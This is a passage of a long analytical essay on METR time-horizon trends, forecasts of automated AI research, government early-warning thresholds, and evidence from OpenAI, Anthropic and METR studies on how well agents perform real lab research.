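| 20 hours | 1.2 hours | 2.9 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 40 hours | 2.3 hours | 5.8 hours | 12 hours |
| 167 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours | 49 hours |
| 500 hours | 29 hours | 72 hours | 147 hours |
| 2,000 hours | 117 hours | 290 hours | 589 hours |

For a 20-hour cycle at a 50% success rate, agents would have passed all three alarm thresholds by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. For a work-month, the best agents have passed the 10-hour threshold and probably the 24-hour one, and the 49-hour threshold is within the uncertainty of the November measurement. A 500-hour project is the first case where agents may not have reached the alarm threshold yet, unless horizons double every 89 days.

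If a government sets its alarm to give notice $T$ assuming a doubling time $D$, and the true doubling time is $D'$, the actual notice is $T \times D'/D$. For example, a government that assumes 207 days and wants a year to prepare would set the work-month alarm at 49 hours. If horizons actually double every 89 days, it has five months. If it instead assumes 89 days, it sets the alarm at 10 hours, and if the true doubling time is 207 days, the notice is 28 months. Any costly restriction that began with the alarm would then run for more than two years before agents reached the horizon that justified it.

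The alarm also depends on any lag between the public models METR usually measures and those inside the labs. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published the results on 5 November 2026. It found that the models behind much of the recent acceleration were unreleased, and that one of them had finished training in July. If public models are four months behind internal ones, the alarm that gives a year's notice of a work-month horizon inside a lab drops from 10, 24 and 49 hours to about 4, 13 and 33.

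METR's investigation also gives a possible example of a late alarm. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared its report with Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that Anthropic seems to have crossed that threshold already. According to the post, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, while METR estimated about 2 times.

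The report estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Those scores aren't time horizons, but if doubling times shortened by the same factor, an alarm that a government had set to give a year's notice would give a little over six months.

A late alarm matters more when preparations take longer, and Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. To give three years' notice of a work-month horizon, the alarm would have to be set at a horizon of 2 minutes for an 89-day doubling time, half an hour for 131 days, and a little over 4 hours for 207 days. Agents have passed all three levels, and GPT-4 had passed the lowest by 2023, when nobody was measuring horizons. The slowest safeguards will therefore be late unless work on them starts on the basis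 of the forecast alone, without waiting for a horizon alarm.

A false alarm can also do harm. Chan and colleagues mention that it could delay progress, possibly including medical treatments, and that governments could abuse powers meant for slowing AI research, for instance by restraining every company except a favoured one. Repeated false alarms would make people less likely to act on the next one. An alarm based on time horizons could easily be false, because horizons measure performance on benchmark tasks. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

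Because of the two kinds of error, different responses need different thresholds. A low threshold makes sense for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as collecting data or rehearsing emergency plans. Restrictions on training or deployment do much more harm if the alarm is false, so they need either a higher horizon threshold or a second piece of evidence from inside the labs. Chan and colleagues propose a similar approach, recommending that preparations be made in advance and activated as evidence emerges.

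Their proposals for gathering that evidence begin with standard reports from AI companies to governments and outside auditors. They write that current reporting rules either cover internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies should report. Some companies publish indicators voluntarily, but the coverage is uneven. The reports Chan and colleagues want would cover three subjects:

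- whether an intelligence explosion is likely, including how far computing power, data, long training runs and tasks that resist automation hold back progress, and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour;
- whether one has begun, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the speed of efficiency gains;
- how well people oversee the systems, including how companies decide to use a new model internally, where they use it for important research decisions and what incidents occur.

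These indicators would fill gaps in a warning system based on time horizons. The share of research that AI produces measures work inside a lab directly, so it could confirm or contradict a benchmark trend. But it shows automation only once it is happening, whereas time horizons can give advance warning.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments pay for independent measurement, require outsiders to evaluate models before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside some companies. They compare these auditors to the inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose systems lead in AI research ability or exceed a set level of it. They propose that countries share incident reports and agree on norms for reporting early-warning indicators. They also want governments to develop ways to act on a warning,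 such as limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period or pausing particular research workloads in data centres.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how far voluntary access can currently go. Its investigators saw unreleased models and measured their progress, which no public benchmark could have done. But according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. To choose a doubling time for its alarm, a government would need to know, among other things, whether bottlenecks will slow progress.

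## Will time horizons keep growing at the same pace?

The dates in the last section assume that horizons keep doubling at a fixed rate. Horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024, and the reports of METR's November update show no sign of a slowdown. There are good arguments both that growth will speed up and that it will slow down. The table shows how much a change in the growth rate would matter. In all three columns, the 50% horizon starts at 40 hours (the rough figure behind the November reports) on 1 September 2026 and doubles once by January 2027.

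| 50% horizon | Doubles every 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Doubles every 7 months from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| 160 hours | May 2027 | April 2027 | August 2027 |
| 640 hours | January 2028 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 2,560 hours | September 2028 | March 2028 | December 2029 |
| 10,240 hours | May 2029 | July 2028 | February 2031 |

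A change in the growth rate makes little difference to when an agent could complete a single research cycle. An agent probably needs a 50% time horizon of 80 to 120 hours to complete a 20-hour cycle four times out of five, and the three paths reach 120 hours within about two months of one another. The paths are up to a year apart for a project of several hundred hours, and at least 21 months apart for work of more than a year.

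In the middle column, the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The number of months that $n$ doublings take is

$$4 + 4(0.9) + \dots + 4(0.9)^{n-1} = 40\,(1 - 0.9^{n})$$

METR draws horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is the same distance up the chart. A fixed doubling time gives a straight line, and shrinking doubling times give a line that bends upwards, which forecasters call superexponential growth. If doubling times from 1 September 2026 onwards shrank so quickly that they never added up to more than 40 months, the horizon would become infinite by 1 January 2030. Taken literally, an infinite horizon means an agent could do whatever a skilled person can, however long the task.

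### Does each doubling get easier?

Long tasks may need few skills that medium ones don't. A researcher who moves from one-hour experiments to ten-hour ones has to learn to keep notes, notice when a plan has gone wrong and reverse an early decision. Moving from a one-year project to a ten-year one requires far fewer new skills. If agents acquire skills at a steady rate, each doubling of their time horizon should take less time than the one before.

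Ajeya Cotra makes a related argument in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Several people can't split up the job of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on everything before it, but dividing a month-long software project among them may be the fastest way to finish it. If most long projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks at most, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers.

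Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that people can do without understanding the whole might take two months. She also reports a colleague's proposal to measure a task by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. The two are nearly equal for the tasks METR has used so far, but for longer tasks the team's time could be much shorter. If so, an agent whose horizon grew steadily in team time would have a horizon that grew faster and faster on METR's current scale.

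This argument is stronger for tasks of several months than for tasks of a few days. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises by about the same amount with each doubling of task length between 30 minutes and 30 hours, so doublings have not become easier over the range where METR has tasks. If AI ever matches people at everything, its time horizon must become infinite, so growth has to speed up at some point, but we can't infer from this when it will.

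The measurements so far fit a constant doubling time and a shrinking one about equally well. Both projections here start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, with a first doubling of four months. A constant doubling time gives 10 hours in April 2026 and 24 hours that September. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the projection is 14 hours in April and 55 in September. All four figures fall within the ranges given earlier, 8.5 to 55 hours for April and 16 to 100 for the autumn. By September 2027 the two projections would reach about 190 hours and more than 10,000 hours, so another year of measurements could easily distinguish them if METR had long enough tasks.

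### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could also speed up because AI helps to develop its successors. The effect on horizons depends on how much of their growth comes from better software, such as new algorithms and training methods, and how much from more computing power. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, uses an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that software accounts for 46% of the growth. If the two contributions simply add up, the doubling time is

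$$D = \frac{131 \text{ days}}{0.54\,c + 0.46\,m}$$

where $c$ is the growth rate of computing power and $m$ is the speed of software progress, each as a multiple of its recent value.

| | Software progress at the recent speed | Twice as fast | Eight times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing as before | 131 days | 90 days | 31 days |
| It grows half as fast | 179 days | 110 days | 33 days |
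| It stops growing | 285 days | 142 days | 36 days |

By this calculation, doubling the speed of software progress would almost make up for a halt in the growth of computing power. The lower rows are probably too optimistic, though, because researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024. The last column uses its median estimate of 8 times. The paper also estimates that the pace would then probably keep accelerating (about 60%). Agents cannot yet do that work. METR's investigators put the speedup at Anthropic at about two times this autumn, which corresponds to the middle column.

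The recent trend already includes whatever help AI gave, so subtracting all of that speedup from today's doubling time would count that help twice. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found a version of this error in its own model, which had treated the present rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI and then added AI's effect on top. That made its predictions too early.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI assistance has already changed the trend. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview made about six months' progress in three on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Over the next two months the index went back to its earlier rate of growth, although Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin thinks the jump came mostly from the model's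 size, which was rumoured to be about five times that of its predecessors, and he expects similar jumps whenever a company trains a new largest model.

Wiblin recorded this in July and had only two data points. METR later estimated that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That estimate deserves more weight because it used unreleased models and covers a longer period. Wiblin's explanation could still be right, because a run of larger models could also make scores rise faster.

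### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

AI assistance could speed up progress once and leave it at the new pace, or each gain could produce a larger one. Tadepalli studies the second possibility, asking whether software progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. He finds that this requires fast enough improvement in both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

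For each of the two, Tadepalli calculates a return. For efficiency, the return is the number of times the supply of AI research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, it is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles. Both returns must be above 1, because new ideas get harder to find and each round of progress has to pay for a more expensive next one. They are

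$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_{\text{capability}} = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The three growth rates $g$ are continuous rates per year, on which 0.69 is one doubling a year:

- Efficiency grows at $g_\nu$ = 0.92, mainly from the falling amount of computing power that models need to reach a fixed score on science questions.
- Research staff grow at $g_R$ = 0.86.
- Horizons grow at $g_h$ = 1.93, which is METR's 131-day doubling, and software's share of that is $s$ = 0.46.
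- The number $\sigma$ = 0.61 measures how easily progress on one research task can replace progress on another.
- The number $k$ = 1.31 describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At this value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

The capability return is 3.45 and the efficiency return is 1.07, barely above the required 1. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the growth rate of horizons would remove almost none. METR's chart could therefore be accurate and still not settle whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration.

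Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, which AI company staff have named as their main constraint. It also assumes that an agent can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, whereas real agents fail many short tasks and complete some long ones. Cunningham and colleagues also separate capability from efficiency in a 2026 paper, but Tadepalli writes that they focus on measuring how strongly progress responds overall, without building the answer up from individual tasks.

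Even if the condition fails, horizons need not slow down. Tadepalli holds researchers and chips fixed, but both are growing quickly. While that growth continues, horizons can keep doubling at a steady rate without a self-sustaining loop.

### Why growth could slow down

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress, and AI companies started from a small base. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training budget, the company can do ten times as much by spending 9% more. If it uses half, doing ten times as much would take 5.5 times the budget. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* gives this rising cost as the main reason to expect a slowdown. The post, written in early 2026, guesses that companies could keep scaling up reinforcement learning for not much more than a year, and that horizons would return to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027. Two years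 of fast growth would still have left horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

METR's 80% horizons have not shown the slowdown that a commenter on the post thought had already begun. They seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower growth after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, but Mythos Preview's 80% horizon a year later was about nine times o3's. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, although METR measured the two models on different task suites. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November also counts against a slowdown in 2026, but it doesn't rule one out in 2027.

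Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate described earlier, has given a different reason to expect a slowdown, according to *METR Time Horizons*. If recent gains came mainly from inference scaling, which means letting models use more computing power on each question, growth should soon return to its pace before 2024, because the extra computing power must be paid for with every use. In January, Wiblin argued that inference scaling might explain more than half of the progress in 2025. He partly withdrew this in July, after Redwood Research found that successful agents cost about 3% as much as a person doing the same task, and that this share had stayed about the same as the tasks grew longer. Agents now use far more computing power, but mostly because the tasks are larger. An AI company could spend about 30 times as much on agents for an important task before a person became cheaper.

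Computing power can't keep growing at its current pace indefinitely, because part of the growth comes from diverting chips and memory from other products, such as phones and games consoles. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge share of the world's output by 2030. After that, computing power can grow only as fast as factories expand. In the arithmetic above, halving its growth lengthens the doubling time from 131 to 179 days, and stopping it lengthens the doubling time to 285 days, unless software progress speeds up. The slowdown would come too late to affect the dates for a research cycle or a typical project.

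Longer tasks also give a model less to learn from. On a task of a few minutes, a model gets its reward quickly and can make thousands of attempts. A research cycle with three days of computer runs gives each copy of the model one result every three days, and the model has to learn about hundreds of decisions from a single pass or fail. Wiblin thinks the amount of feedback may be the best predictor of where AI improves fastest. He adds that nobody outside the labs knows how far training on easily checked tasks carries over to other tasks. This difficulty grows with every doubling, so it is the most direct objection to the idea that each doubling gets easier. Cotra's argument is a partial answer, since companies might need to train agents only on tasks of a week or two if longer projects divide well into shorter ones.

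Researchers disagree about these limits. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven mentioned computing power as a constraint and five mentioned data. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the unreleased systems, but they also have reasons to believe in what they are building. Some of the more sceptical interviewees said that companies dependent on investors tend to exaggerate.

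### What forecasters expect

The forecasts below are for different milestones, including the automated coder described earlier. Only Cotra's are for METR's horizons.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 (20th to 80th percentile: 15–40 hours) |
| Cotra | February 2026 | 50% horizon of over 100 hours at the end of 2026 |
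| Thomas Kwa, METR | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated in about 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (median) |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2030 (median) |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research "plausible" in 2028, but a real chance of the mid-2030s |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

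The AI Futures Project's April medians were more than a year earlier than those from three months before, when Kokotajlo's was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. This was partly because they had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kwa's forecast comes from an eight-parameter model that METR published as a simpler version of the AI Futures Project's model.

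In August the group's medians moved slightly earlier again, but its main method changed. People disagreed so much about whether horizons would steepen that the same measurements could give vastly different dates. The new method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an excess that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

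$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which ends in about May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. The figure Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, 1.04 from a METR study, would move it back to spring 2030.

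The group got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and AI company revenue, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters used judgement to choose each method's inputs. They acknowledge that their choices may have favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs for the full one.

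Lifland and Halstead both set their final forecasts later than the model's. Lifland thinks a shortage of training data could delay progress. Halstead, who put the chance by January 2030 at 60% rather than the model's 70%, thinks agents' honesty and reliability might improve more slowly than their technical skill and hold back the uplift. All the August forecasts are also conditional on companies going as fast as the technology allows, so a deliberate pause would push the dates back.

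### How earlier extrapolations turned out

The seven-month doubling time that METR estimated in March 2025 was too long. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour, it implies about 3 hours in February 2026, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12. The four-month doubling time that METR also suggested in March 2025 came closer, since it implies about 7 hours, which is within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

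Cotra allowed for a faster trend in her January forecast, but it was still too low. Her 80th percentile for the end of the year was 40 hours, which the autumn reports had already reached. She had abandoned the forecast in February, partly because Opus 4.6 could, at least some of the time, solve 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours. Her new forecast of over 100 hours may be a little high. If the time horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 86 hours at the end of December, though it would be hard to distinguish that from 100 hours using METR's current tasks.

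Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also underestimated progress twice in a few months. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above his expectations, and so was Opus 4.6, even after he had taken the first two into account. A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 thought that if METR's trend was right, "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away. At the seven-month rate, this would have taken until mid-2028, but the reported horizon reached 40 hours about a year after the interview.

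The best-known forecast that proved too fast is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, extended METR's trend and separately considered how the doubling time would change without help from AI. In April 2026 the group judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it raised its estimate to 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a year earlier than Kokotajlo's April median.

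One of the scenario's weakest predictions was how much AI would speed up research. In a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP, *50*), Lifland recalled that the scenario had AI speeding up software progress 1.5 times by early 2026. The group has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Forecasters who extrapolated time horizons therefore mostly underestimated their growth, while those who predicted the effect of longer horizons on AI research overestimated it, at least until METR's estimate for Anthropic in November.

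## Do measured time horizons carry over to research inside AI labs?

Measured time horizons carry over only in part. Agents' horizons are roughly 10 to 20 times shorter on the tasks that researchers at AI companies give them than on METR's benchmark. Some of that gap may come from counting hours differently, and some from vague requests that no agent could complete. The clearest sign of a real gap is that agents do much worse when nobody has defined the measure of success in advance.

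Until late 2026 there was little evidence either way. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that the available data were mostly benchmark scores, which may not reflect the amount of real research that agents do. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published figures on their staff's use of agents. METR and a Princeton-led group have also tested agents on research problems that people had already worked on.

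### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI published its first figures on 6 September 2026. It ran an AI classifier over its researchers' coding-agent sessions. For each task, the classifier estimated how long a person would have taken and looked for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and any point on the monthly chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

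Success rates generally rose from January to July for both short and long tasks. But these successes include tasks in which a researcher intervened. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A few days is 16 to 40 expert-hours, about as long as a research cycle. However, a well-defined task usually starts after someone has chosen the hypothesis. The definition also allows human direction, so an agent that needs a correction every few hours could meet it, whereas a 20-hour time horizon is measured without any corrections.

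The first two rows of the table show success rates that OpenAI published in November for tasks that agents completed on their own. The last two rows come from drawing METR's curve through the two rates for each month, and were not published by OpenAI. The curve uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
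| Unaided success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend. The estimate is crude because two points are too few to test the shape of the curve, and the 80% horizons are at least ten times shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

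Success varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives broader categories for August to October, with 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

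A research cycle needs most of these kinds of work, and one failed step can spoil the result. Multiplying the rates wouldn't give a reliable success rate for the whole cycle, because the tasks differ in length and an agent that launches runs badly may still write good analysis code. But the rates suggest that an agent attempting a whole cycle would fail mostly at building the experiment and getting it to run. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

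### Fifteen minutes, and whether it is growing

The best-known reading of OpenAI's data, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more pessimistic. Naam used the September chart, which separates tasks that agents did alone from tasks they did with help. He found that agents succeeded alone on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that their unaided success rate for January to July as a whole fell to 80% at a task length of roughly 15 minutes, and found July similar to the average. He concluded that real AI research is at least ten times harder for agents than benchmarks suggest.

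The 80% horizon of 15 minutes is Naam's estimate, since OpenAI did not publish one, but it fits the figures. The two curves behind the table above both predict about 88% success on a seven-minute task, close to the 86% in the chart. The apparent lack of growth doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement that success rates rose, because OpenAI also counted tasks done with human help.

In the November figures, unaided success doubled on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight, yet the implied 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. Naam is therefore probably right that the 80% horizon barely moved, but agents still improved a lot on longer tasks.

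One explanation is that some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and, on METR's curve with a slope of 1, an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Suppose also that a tenth of the requests it receives are impossible, for instance because the researcher left out a file. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the agent has to complete 89% of the possible tasks, which it can do only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. The impossible requests therefore halve its 80% horizon but reduce its 50% horizon only to 96 minutes.

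In a follow-up post in November, Naam tried to correct for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and still got an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 80% horizon at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model, was about nine minutes. If the corrections are about right, bad requests explain only a small part of the gap between the labs' figures and METR's.

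### How much of its research Anthropic says Claude leads

Anthropic's figures look far better than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic measures something different. It sorted sessions with its coding agent by difficulty instead of length, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems. A copy of Claude judged whether the agent had clearly succeeded without the user correcting it. By May 2026 the agent succeeded on 76% of the open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Those tasks included the investigation of crashing training jobs described earlier.

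Five months later, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Anthropic's models were probably not that much better. The two companies' results may differ partly because an open-ended task can be short, an AI judge may be lenient with a similar model, and researchers at the two companies may delegate different work. Neither company has published enough examples for outsiders to compare their standards.

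In September Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic used its own models to rate its research and development tasks on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale of automation, based on Slack messages and other internal work records. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

In *AI is now building AI* (2026), Raj describes level 4, "leading", as the level at which Claude can do most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, while a person supervises. At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so a person was still closely directing Claude for nearly two-thirds of it. None of the work was at level 5, full automation.

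Even when Claude leads, a person chooses the problem, writes the prompt and watches the work. The index also can't be converted into hours, because it doesn't measure how long the tasks that Claude leads would take a person, or how often Claude gets them right. A lab could reach 26% by handing over many two-hour tasks, even if its agents couldn't complete a 20-hour cycle. Outsiders may soon be able to check the ratings, since Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026).

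*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes METR's investigators at Anthropic, who guessed that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration in the company's progress, perhaps 80%. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If METR's guess is right, agents that need supervision can speed up research considerably, even while their unaided time horizons on lab tasks are a few hours.

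### When does a person become better value than an agent?

In July 2026, METR tried comparing agents with researchers by money spent instead of task length. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which it improves the result as much as a person would with the same budget. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

An expenditure horizon exists only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do, as they did in RE-Bench and PaperBench. Otherwise, the agent and human curves would never cross. METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent can reach only some of the apples, so it quickly picks those and then gains little from further spending, even on a second run. METR notes that if agents stopped running out sooner across frontier AI research, this would meet many definitions of automated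 research.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, using its estimate that a person needs about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records between them, and they described six of those records in detail. The six took 5 to 40 hours each, 142 hours in total, and together made training 9.8% faster, which is about 14 hours of work for each percentage point.

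The AI model that made the other estimate, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind the recent records. It estimated 10 hours per percentage point, but its estimates for the six records from the interviews were about 37% too low. Correcting for this gave the 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost per percentage point had stayed about the same since January 2025, although METR expected improvements to get harder to find.

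METR then gave six AI models one run each at the problem, starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000. The agents had 32 GPUs for experiments and could time their solutions as often as they liked. If an agent claimed progress, METR re-ran its solution at least 40 times afterwards, because running times vary and an agent can easily mistake a lucky run for an improvement.

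GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, speeding up training by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 sped it up by about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The acceptable ideas produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. METR concluded that autonomous agents had contributed little to progress in the speedrun so far.

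Dividing the dollar figures by $150 an hour converts them to hours of human work. Opus 4.8's $3,300 is 22 hours, about the length of one research cycle and slightly less than the 24 hours the contributors spent on an average record. The next table shows how much these figures depend on the assumed cost of a person's progress.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (48 minutes) | $160 (64 minutes) |
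| $2,500 | $3,300 (22 hours) | $2,300 (15 hours) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (96 hours) | $9,400 (63 hours) |

The true human cost is probably above $2,500, because METR couldn't count all the effort that led to the records. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and chatting about ideas, which adds about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. The papers that inspired some of the records also took time to produce. A higher human cost would lengthen the agents' horizons.

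But the 22 hours means only that, in one run on one problem, Opus 4.8 found as much as a person would have found in that time. It isn't a time horizon, which would mean that Opus 4.8 completes half of 22-hour tasks. Computing power for experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, while the figure for people covers only labour, and METR calls converting to hours awkward in such a case. METR thinks a more efficient setup would cut the agents' costs without changing the horizons much.

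The choice of problem could also have made the result too low or too high. Agents had already contributed to the March record, so later agents had less to find. A model's score would be too high if its developer had trained it on the speedrun, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it did this. METR discarded some earlier runs that started from a 2024 record because the agents seemed to remember improvements people had made since. The study also leaves out people working with agents, which is how labs mostly do research.

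Even so, there is no sign of the gap in OpenAI's data in the speedrun, where Opus 4.8 matched about 22 hours of work by people who knew the code well. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's benchmark. Both the speedrun and the benchmark give the agent a fixed goal and a program that scores every attempt.

### Two unpublished research questions

Agents do much worse when the task has no fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables has seen. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed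 the agent's version as if for the conference.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days with $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU budget. It did all of the engineering without help. It read the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset a full paper. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The result surprised the study's collaborators, as nine of the eleven who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

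Both papers failed anyway. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. They thought the agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the reviewers' own first ideas, but had dropped them after weak tests on small or made-up datasets. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

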